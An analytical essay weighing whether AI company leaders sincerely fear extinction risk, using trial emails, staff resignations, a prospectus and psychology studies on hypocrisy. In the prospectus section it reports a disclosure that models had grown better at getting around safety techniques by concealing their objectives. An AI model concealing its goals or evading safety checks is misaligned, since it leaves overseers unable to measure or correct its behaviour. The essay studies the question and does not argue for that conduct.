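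Nobody can observe a belief directly, and much of the evidence is weaker than it looks because an insincere executive could also have produced it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing its probability if the executive is sincere by its probability if he isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sincere executives would sign a statement about extinction, and that 60% of cynics would sign it for the publicity. A signature then has a ratio of 1.5, and someone who initially thought an executive was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that only to 60%. A private message that 90% of sincere executives might write, but only 10% of cynics, has a ratio of 9 and should move the same person from 50% to 90%.

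### Before there was a product

Altman's 2015 post on machine intelligence does well on this test, because he had no AI company to promote when he wrote it. The emails he sent Musk later that year are harder to interpret. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes one from June 2015 in which Altman proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, where "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in the same exchange proposed that Musk commit $100 million. Musk was already well known for fearing AI, so a fundraiser who cared nothing about safety might have written much the same to him.

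In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei and five colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper on how machines could do harm by accident. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over a vase in its way, find a trick for earning its reward without cleaning anything, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. The subject offered little money or fame then, so a cynic had little reason to choose it. But Amodei and his colleagues set aside the fear of superintelligence, on the grounds that people could usually discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. The paper is good evidence that he worried early about machines doing what nobody intended, but weak evidence that he expected them to kill everyone.

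### Emails, texts and a journal

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the company's charitable purpose, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. The case made public many of the founders' private messages.

In November 2015, Musk told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". Musk meant that he himself should give the new laboratory his time, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He thought his fear of AI obliged him to build it, whereas critics today treat building it as evidence that executives aren't afraid.

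The founders also talked about the danger of AI among themselves. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a call in September 2017 in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading researcher, said the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, and AGI means AI that matches people across the board. In the same call Musk showed concern for how things would look, saying that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

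Much of the private fear was about who would control the technology. Field quotes an email from that month in which Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he, like them, feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and told him that the structure he was asking for would let him become the dictator. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and complaining that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. These questions were about his ambition and don't suggest that his colleagues thought he was faking a belief in the danger.

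Brockman's journal is the most useful record, because he was writing for himself. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Another reads, "It would be nice to be making the billions". *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motive that "definitely mattered" to him. Brockman also wrote in the journal that he could not tell Musk that he and his colleagues were committed to remaining a nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

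A man who wrote down his greed and his worry about lying might also have written that the talk of danger was a story for donors. Nothing in these extracts suggests that it was, and Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to show the jury such an entry. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because lawyers on each side chose what to quote. The extracts are also about money and control, so they contain hardly any fear of extinction.

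In his private notes, Brockman made a version of the argument from conduct against Musk. In November 2017, after talking to Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis, he wrote that Musk wasn't going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman continued, "then why not?"

The court never examined whether anyone believed in the danger. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told it that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was ironic that his client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact space". She added that some people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands, but said the court would not get into that. SecurityWeek reported that she also warned the lawyers not to get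 "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI.

The defence argued that Musk had done the things he was criticising, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, PBS reported.

The trial damaged Altman's general credibility. Musk's lawyers confronted him with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, and he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). If listeners trust him less as a result, they should be more skeptical of his reassurances as well as his warnings.

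### People who left and people who stayed

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In the next sentence of the post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is better evidence than his denial, because if the warnings were hype, one would expect these people to be calmer in private than in public.

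Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than two hours later that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said publicly, weeks before a share sale, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Someone trying to sell Anthropic as the careful AI company would have said that the danger was enormous and that the company knew what to do about it.

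Others backed them. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Then Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, objects that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei had just proposed a slower pace.

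Coxon's statement cost him money. He gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. But there are reasons for caution. He had joined Anthropic only in July, and he worked on training models, not on safety. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had planned the publicity. A columnist in Fortune (2026) wanted more information and "receipts". This last objection matters most here, because Coxon didn't name the frightened executives in his post or publish anything they had written. He is a direct witness to what staff believe, and several colleagues support him, but his account of what the chief executives believe rests on what he says he heard.

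The statements of people who leave are harder to explain away, because someone who quits in anger is well placed to expose a bluff and has little reason to protect it. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Both warned about safety when they left, as Coxon did, and none of the three accused his bosses of inventing the danger. David Krueger, a researcher who worked on the problem before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He conceded that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and that some of them wanted to make "tons of money".

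Insiders can still share a company's illusions. Coxon went to Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, a news site. Many of his colleagues presumably did the same, so the company brings together people who were already worried. The journalist Kevin Roose visited in 2023 and found dread everywhere. In a passage that Willison quotes, he compared himself to a food writer whose hosts only wanted to talk about food poisoning. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks an ideology of technological salvation has influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees, who see themselves as something like prophets. He doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent. If he is right, the insiders are mistaken but sincere.

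### Ninety-three pages of risk

In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 pages out of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX. In the most quoted sentence, the company writes that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in full in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

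The warning in Anthropic's prospectus may reveal little about what its executives believe, because legal liability mainly encourages companies to disclose dangers. The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by its earlier warnings, which helped its brand, whereas it made this one under legal liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits something important that it should have disclosed, and they need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a company lists a danger and the danger comes true, investors will find it harder to say that nobody told them. If it lists one that never comes true, it usually loses nothing. Lawyers therefore tend to include every serious danger they can think of.

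Anthropic had a particular reason to include extinction, because less than seven weeks earlier its head of alignment science had told millions of people that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. A company run entirely by cynics would have needed to mention extinction too, so its inclusion is almost no evidence of whether the executives are sincere.

The wording also doesn't commit anyone to the belief, since "concerns have been raised" would be true even if every executive thought the concerns ridiculous. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

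Other passages are more informative than the sentence about extinction because they describe Anthropic's own products, though the same law explains why the company included them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

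### What the signals cost

A costly signal is an act that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. To judge one, it helps to know how much the person gave up, how much they had, and whether the act expresses the belief in question.

The largest sum by far is the 80% of their shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their holdings at $99.3 billion using the last private share price, which makes the pledge worth $79.4 billion. At the $83 a share investors paid in November, their holdings would be worth about $140 billion, and the 20% they plan to keep would average about $4 billion per founder.

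The founders can revoke the pledge, and they have not settled when they will give or to whom. They also won't lose control by giving. Through a company of their own, they together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and each of them can remain a member of that company after giving away 98% of their shares. Most importantly, Amodei explained the pledge in his January essay as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. If he keeps it, he will have shown that he isn't in AI mainly for the money, but someone who didn't believe in the extinction risk could make the same pledge.

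Anthropic also lost business by refusing to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. The Pentagon contract, announced in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the designation may also drive away other customers. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes accept a loss for a principle it has announced, though this principle was not about extinction.

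| Act | What it cost | Compared with the whole | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | About $79 billion, if they keep it | 80% of their Anthropic shares | AI will concentrate wealth dangerously |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other customers | About 1% of half a year's revenue, for the contract alone | Some uses of AI are wrong |
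| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks of training | About a ninth of a year | The model needs better security and alignment |
| Musk's donations to OpenAI | About $38 million | Roughly 0.2% of his fortune in 2017 | AI should be in safer hands than Google's |
| Coxon's resignation | His Anthropic stock options | All of them, after about two months | The companies are gambling with people's lives |

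Of Anthropic's actions, the delay to its next model bears most directly on loss of control, and it was short. Coxon showed the fear most clearly by resigning, but he isn't an executive. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale brought in billions. Thomas's statement may well be true, but he gives up nothing by making it unless somebody offers him that trade.

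Safety spending would be better evidence of what the executives believe if the companies disclosed what share of their budgets it takes. OpenAI promised a specific share in 2023 but reportedly delivered far less.

### What self-deception would look like

People usually deceive themselves about things they would like to be true. Executives have little reason to want AI to be deadly, except that it makes their work sound important. They have strong reasons to want to believe that their own company is the right one to build it, so they are more likely to deceive themselves about that.

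Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as racing because they trust no rival to act responsibly, which fits this pattern. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. That hope may be justified, but it is also convenient for the companies, because it makes building the dangerous models their safety plan.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that the episode exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes in the risk but nobody dares to stop alone. But an executive who really is trapped will say the same things in interviews as one who has persuaded himself that he is. They should behave differently when a way out appears. The trapped executive will look for a verifiable agreement and accept the sacrifices it requires, while the other will find something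 wrong with each proposal. The companies have only just started discussing shared limits, so there is little evidence yet of how their executives will behave.

### Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Amodei. He worked on AI risk before it was fashionable, his staff describe the fear as real, and a senior employee publicly contradicted the company's sales pitch while agreeing with the warning. The pledge weakens the idea that he is only after money. None of this confirms that he believes his 25% estimate, which he might have rounded up or down for an audience. The prospectus adds almost no evidence.

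The best evidence that Altman is sincere is his 2015 warning, which is also the oldest evidence. His tone has changed several times since then, and former colleagues have questioned both his motives and his honesty. Coxon, who worked at both companies, wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", though Altman may be more worried than they are. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which doesn't fit the idea that he invented dangers to raise the share price. But Musk's lawyers pointed to his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as the payments firm Stripe and the fusion company Helion. It is reasonable to think that he believed his warning in 2015 and to be unsure how much of it he believes now.

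Musk's private messages match his public statements. In February 2023, after Altman complained that his attacks hurt, Musk apologised by text but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". That text alone is weak evidence because he was about to become a competitor, but the emails from 2015 and 2016 are consistent with it. In April 2016, while arranging to buy OpenAI a supercomputer, he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that he hoped he was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

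Elon Musk's actions fit a narrower fear, that other people would control AI. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, for Tesla, and in August he held back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. OpenAI says that he then demanded full control and, when the founders discussed succession, talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this while it was fighting him in court, and he may dispute it. He could sincerely believe both that AI might destroy civilisation and that it would be fine if he ran it.

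There is little evidence of what Hassabis believes. He signed the 2023 statement and endorsed pacing in September 2026. According to press reports at the time, DeepMind's founders also pressed Google to set up an ethics board when they sold it the company in 2014, which would have been an odd demand if they thought the technology harmless. The trial exhibits that Field describes mention him only as the rival whom the others feared, and Turner's post is about DeepMind's researchers, not Hassabis. There is no good reason to call him insincere, but much of the case for his sincerity rests on public statements that an insincere person could also have made.

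### A fear that comes second

The two simplest accounts, that the executives are lying and that fear governs what they do, both fit this record badly. Karpf takes a position between them. He trusts Amodei's sincerity, but not Altman's or Musk's. He says Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and he expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Judging by the emails, Karpf is probably too hard on Musk, whose fear seems real.

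Karpf's account predicts something that a simple charge of lying doesn't. If Amodei's fear is real but comes second, he should act on it when the setback to Anthropic is moderate, and stop when Anthropic would lose its place in the race. That is roughly what has happened so far. Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, let in outside evaluators and held back Mythos, but dropped its promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier by itself, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had called AI improving AI a reason to slow down.

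Amodei could answer that staying in the race is how he acts on his fear, and that his ambition serves the safety work. He may believe this, but it would be easier to accept if he had said in advance what would make him give up the lead. Without that, outsiders can't tell an executive who puts safety first and thinks he must win from one who simply wants to win. Brockman, who has left the fullest private record of mixed motives, called the money secondary, but he was testifying as a defendant, and even his journal can't show which motive he would have followed if forced to choose.

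## How do audiences react to people who do not act on their own warnings?

Outsiders may never learn what the executives believe, but they still have to decide how seriously to take the warnings. Psychologists have studied how people react to speakers who ignore their own advice. Their experiments concern climate change, solar panels and everyday wrongs such as illegal downloading, so any lesson for AI is an extrapolation. The experiments also don't establish how people should react, and some of the reactions they found are hard to defend.

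### The climate scientist with a big house

In a study described in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans online. Each participant read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy, and the researcher's own energy use varied between participants. Participants rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. Researchers who used little energy at home averaged 0.55, and those who used a lot averaged zero.

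*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a question about public policy. Participants imagined a talk by a leading researcher with more than 150 publications, who told the audience to fly less and save energy at home, then recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone in the audience asked about his own energy use. In one version he had a modest home and a low energy bill, and in the other he had a large home and a high bill, and had not yet bought efficient appliances.

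The man's credibility averaged 0.51 when he had a modest home and 0.07 when he had a large one, a drop of 22% of the scale. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale (about 5% of the scale) for five of the six policies and by an insignificant 0.07 points for renewable energy.

Some of the drop in credibility comes from the measure itself, because two of its six statements are about the researcher's behaviour, including whether it is consistent with his advice. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and the study did not measure whether they later saved energy or voted differently.

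Audiences can reasonably doubt the sincerity of a man who tells others to save energy and wastes it himself. But his heating bill is not evidence about whether a carbon tax would cut emissions, so the drop in support for his policy, though smaller, is harder to justify.

In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and her colleagues tested whether a speaker can regain trust. Researchers who had reduced their footprints scored about as well as those with low footprints in the 2016 study. Partial changes worked roughly as well as complete ones, even though in one partial version the researcher had only fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. In the complete version, he had moved to a smaller house, insulated it and put solar panels on the roof.

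People's reactions also do not closely follow the harm a speaker does. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about his flights, although flying adds much more to his emissions. Attari and her colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying as part of the job. If audiences treat AI executives the same way, a modest gesture such as delaying training by six weeks could restore much of a company's credibility while leaving most of the risk in place.

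### Eating the mushroom

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that people guard against deception by looking for costly signals of belief, which he calls credibility-enhancing displays. *Explaining costly religious practices* repeats one of his examples, in which a person who claims that blue mushrooms are safe to eat is much more believable if they eat them.

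Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, tested the theory on a campaign to install solar panels on American homes. Each town had a volunteer organiser who encouraged other residents to sign up. In the published version (2018), which covers 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't.

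Organisers who bought solar panels may have persuaded more households because they were keener, not because they had panels themselves. The draft of the paper addressed this by using the fact that some organisers' roofs were unsuitable for panels, which has nothing to do with enthusiasm. It still estimated that an organiser's own installation led about 27 more households in the town to install. On this estimate, organisers with shaded roofs persuaded fewer people even though they had a good excuse, perhaps because their neighbours never heard it. When AI executives say they can't stop because of their rivals, the excuse is widely known, but many people don't accept it.

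Kraft-Todd and his colleagues then ran experiments to find out why conduct mattered. In the first, 200 people read an organiser's appeal and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to install panels. They averaged 5.06 if he had installed panels himself and 3.97 if he hadn't (Cohen's *d* = 0.75). Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

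In the next experiment, 399 people also learned what the organiser had said about solar power when he thought he was speaking in confidence. An organiser who had no panels but privately believed in them averaged 4.89, while one who had panels but privately doubted them averaged 2.46 (*d* = 1.54). People evidently treated his conduct mainly as evidence of his beliefs, so it mattered much less once they had better evidence. A third experiment, with 1,206 people, found a smaller effect (*d* = 0.33) across four other unusual habits, such as wearing a face mask when ill.

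These reactions are fairly sensible. Someone thinking of buying solar panels has good reason to care what a well-informed neighbour really thinks of them.

An executive who warns about AI while building it is like a man who says a mushroom is deadly and keeps eating it, so Henrich's theory predicts that many listeners will conclude he doesn't mean it. That conclusion may not be justified, because the man could keep himself safe by not eating the mushroom, whereas an executive who stopped building would still be exposed to his rivals' models. The solar experiments suggest that evidence of private fear would persuade people more than a public warning. Coxon's account of his frightened colleagues is evidence of this kind, but his readers had only his word for it, whereas the participants in the experiment took the overheard remark as a fact.

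### Owning up

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale argue that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. A hypocrite who condemns a wrong implies that he doesn't commit it, and gets credit he hasn't earned.

In the first of their five studies on this explanation, 619 people read about characters discussing wrongs such as cheating in an exam or using performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only when they didn't know whether he committed it himself. Condemning the wrong improved his reputation more than saying outright that he didn't commit it.

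The third study compared 451 people's opinions of characters who all did the same thing, such as downloading music illegally. Participants thought worst of the hypocrites, who had condemned it, slightly better of the liars, who had falsely denied doing it (*d* = 0.26), and better still of those who had said nothing (*d* = 0.57 compared with the liars). In a later replication with 338 people, participants again thought worse of the liars than of those who had said nothing. The replication found no clear difference between liars and hypocrites, but it was too small to rule one out.

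The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a wrong but admit that they sometimes commit it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Jordan called the extent of this forgiveness "striking". In the final study, confessing to a different but equally serious wrong did not improve participants' judgments.

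Amodei resembles the honest hypocrite. Anyone who hears his warnings knows that he is involved in building AI, and he admits that a leading company speeds up the field. If Jordan and her colleagues are right, this openness should soften people's reaction to him. It won't help with Anthropic's safety branding, because a promise to hold back signals how the company itself will behave, and people who relied on that promise may feel duped now that Anthropic has withdrawn it. Admitting smaller mistakes, such as the "second place" remark, won't placate anyone who is angry about the promise to pause.

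Admitting the conflict also does not make the technology safer. A driver who announces that he is drunk is not a hypocrite, but his passengers are in as much danger as before. The wrongs in Jordan's studies were mostly minor and did not harm the people judging them. Those people might have been less forgiving if the wrongs had endangered their own lives.

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in all, that compared people who preach strict honesty but tell lies with people who say that lying is sometimes acceptable and act accordingly. Openly admitting to flexible standards could hurt a speaker more than hypocrisy did. Anthropic's February policy is openly flexible in this way, while Amodei's later promise to take "as long as is necessary" is stricter. If people judge promises about safety the way they judge statements about honesty, they will prefer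 the stricter promise, even if the company is less likely to keep it.

### Doing good for money

Anthropic sells itself as careful, so it invites suspicion in a way that a company with purely commercial aims does not. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, tested this kind of suspicion by repeating two earlier experiments with 501 Americans. Participants read about Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores and wants good publicity. In one version he gives several million dollars to a children's hospital to get it. In another he spends the money on advertising. Some participants also read a reminder that Mulberry could have chosen the other option. They rated him on a nine-point scale:

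| What Mulberry did with the money | No reminder | Reminded of the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it to the hospital | 5.28 | 6.56 |
| Spent it on advertising | 6.76 | 5.58 |

Without the reminder, people thought considerably less of Mulberry when he helped sick children (*d* = 0.84) and considered him more deceptive. This is hard to defend as a moral judgement, since his motive was the same in both cases and the hospital got millions of dollars in only one. The participants seem to have agreed once the reminder prompted them to compare the two cases.

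In the other experiment, participants choosing a fundraiser were more willing to give up money to avoid one who took a share of the profits when the funds were for a charity than when they were for a corporation.

An AI company that mixes safety with profit may therefore get a worse reception than one that claims to want only profit. This could be partly why Anthropic, which got the best safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, is also the company that more than 1,000 people signed a statement against. Its defenders can likewise remind critics that it could have spent its safety budget on a faster product. But neither of Mulberry's options hurt anyone, whereas critics of Anthropic compare it with a third option, building no frontier models at all, and the company would look worse in that comparison.

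### The advantage of keeping quiet

*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) reports two studies with 962 Americans in total. In the larger one, 706 people read social media posts about politicians who harmed the environment, for instance by using private jets. Participants rated the behaviour less acceptable in politicians who had spoken up for the climate (2.83 on average) than in those who hadn't (3.49), although the harm was the same. The effect was modest (*r* = 0.24).

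The penalty was smaller among people who strongly supported climate policies, and when the hypocrite shared the reader's politics. Participants also divided an imaginary $100 between three charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Reading about hypocrisy did not significantly change how much they gave to environmental causes. As in Attari's experiments, hypocrisy hurt people's opinion of the speaker more than their support for the cause.

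If people judge AI executives in the same way, they will think better of a chief executive who builds AI and never mentions extinction than of one who builds it just as fast and warns about it. That would reward executives for saying little about the danger, which is bad for the public because people need to hear about it whoever is causing it.

The finding about strong supporters fits the AI debate less well. Some of the people most worried about AI, such as Häggström and Soares, are among the companies' harshest critics. But they object mainly to the companies building AI, and would presumably object just as strongly if the executives gave no warnings.

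The main limit on applying the climate research to AI is that a frontier company's models are themselves the alleged danger, whereas a climate scientist's flight adds almost nothing to global warming. An audience that turns against the scientist for flying is reacting to the inconsistency and hardly at all to the damage. Anger at an AI executive may instead be anger at the risk he is creating, and there is no reason for that to fade when he admits what he is doing. The experiments can only help explain the part of the reaction that is about his words. Whether he has the standing to blame others is a separate question.

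The researcher in Attari's experiments told people to save energy at home, and they could refuse because he hadn't done so himself. But the executives mostly ask governments and rival companies to act, so the closest parallel in her experiments is support for public policy, where the speaker's own energy use had a small effect.

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios. Some commentators dismissed Hubinger's post supporting him as fear marketing, and many of the others called it a public relations blunder. The first group doubted Hubinger's sincerity, while the second assumed he had told the truth at a bad time.

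Axios also says that insiders and outsiders talk about risk differently. Inside a laboratory, people may cite a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty about something new. To most people, it would sound like Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Axios reports that people outside the companies were increasingly hearing the warnings as a safety alarm. They seem to have understood Hubinger well enough, because he did mean that AI might kill everyone.

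View counts and headlines can't show how many people believed the warnings. A poll to measure this would have to ask separately whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether the executives think so, and whether people trust their companies to prevent it. A single question about trust wouldn't distinguish these beliefs, because someone who distrusts Anthropic might think its warnings are hype, or might believe them and want the company to stop building AI.

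## What does the executives' conduct show about the risk itself?

If the critics are right that the executives' warnings are mostly marketing, anyone who began to worry about AI because of those warnings has reason to worry less. How much less depends on what they thought beforehand, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious rather than negligible risk to humanity. (This is different from his p(doom), the probability that the catastrophe happens.) An AI executive then warns him that the danger is real, and he judges that an executive would be twice as likely to say this if it were true than if it were false. His odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

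The listener later learns that the executive says such things mainly to impress investors. An executive with that motive would probably have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, so the listener cuts the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.1. His odds are now 1.1 to 9, a probability of about 11%. If the warning had been equally likely with or without a danger, the ratio would be 1 and his estimate would return to 10% rather than fall to zero, because the 10% never came from the executive.

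A cynic could argue that because tobacco companies hid the dangers of their product, a company that advertises a danger perhaps has none to hide. If executives were half as likely to give loud warnings when the danger was real as when it was not, a warning would lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. But Coxon described executives who warn in public and are more frightened in private, which is not what the cynic would expect.

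### Would they build it if they thought it deadly?

Some critics disregard the warnings and treat the executives' decision to keep building AI as evidence about the risk. The executives see models that nobody outside their companies has used, they know the internal test results, and they would die along with everyone else. If they keep building anyway, perhaps they privately think it is safe, and a well-informed person's private opinion is better evidence than what that person says in public.

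Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of building AI if the risk is small and a 70% chance if it is large. The likelihood ratio is then 70/90, so learning that the executive is building AI lowers the listener's estimate that the risk is large from 18% to about 15%. If he has written off the warning as marketing, his estimate falls from 11% to about 9%, slightly below the 10% he started with. But if he knew that the companies were building AI when he settled on 10%, he has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again.

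For an executive's decision to build AI to lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the risk is large from 10% to 1%, executives would have to be eleven times as likely to build when the risk was small as when it was large. That would mean only about 8% of executives would build if the risk was large. Few industries have shown that much restraint. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better".

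Those companies mostly harmed other people, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the executives too. This is the best reason to expect a frightened executive to stop. But stopping wouldn't protect him while his rivals carried on, so his decision to build is only weak evidence that he isn't frightened.

The more the race drives executives' decision to build AI, the less that decision depends on the risk. If 95% of executives would build when the risk was small and 93% when it was large, a listener who saw an 18% chance that the risk was large would barely change that estimate on learning that an executive was building. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no company in the race, described this pressure in an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. He called Anthropic "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to compete, and added that the law requires companies to seek profits for shareholders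 but does not require them "to not wipe out human beings".

People can also work on AI without thinking it is safe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and most of them presumably kept working on AI.

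### Who ends up running an AI company

Suppose a hundred equally well-informed people estimate the risk at anywhere from 1% to 60%. Those with the lowest estimates are the most likely to found AI companies, and those with the highest are the most likely to refuse to work on AI at all. The founders will therefore be fairly relaxed whether the true risk is 5% or 30%, because in either case somebody will have guessed low. Philosophers call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a risky step, the person who most underestimates the risk is the most likely to take it.

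Departures have the same effect inside the companies, because each time a worried employee resigns, the remaining staff are slightly less worried on average. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon left Anthropic.

Selection favours calm people, but it also favours founders with great faith in the technology. Someone who runs a frontier company is therefore likely to think that AI will be extremely powerful and that he can handle it. An outsider should discount both his alarm about the technology and his confidence in his own company.

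People who find it reassuring that the executives keep building assume that those who build AI are the best judges of its dangers, the same assumption that Ball criticised in the coverage of Coxon's resignation. Grace and her colleagues warn that the people they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who pronounce on safety to a cement expert who thinks he knows where to put the emergency exits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites sociologists' finding that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If so, an insider's confidence should make listeners a little suspicious.

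### People without a company to promote

People feared losing control of machines long before the AI industry existed. ABC11 reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned within the decade that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

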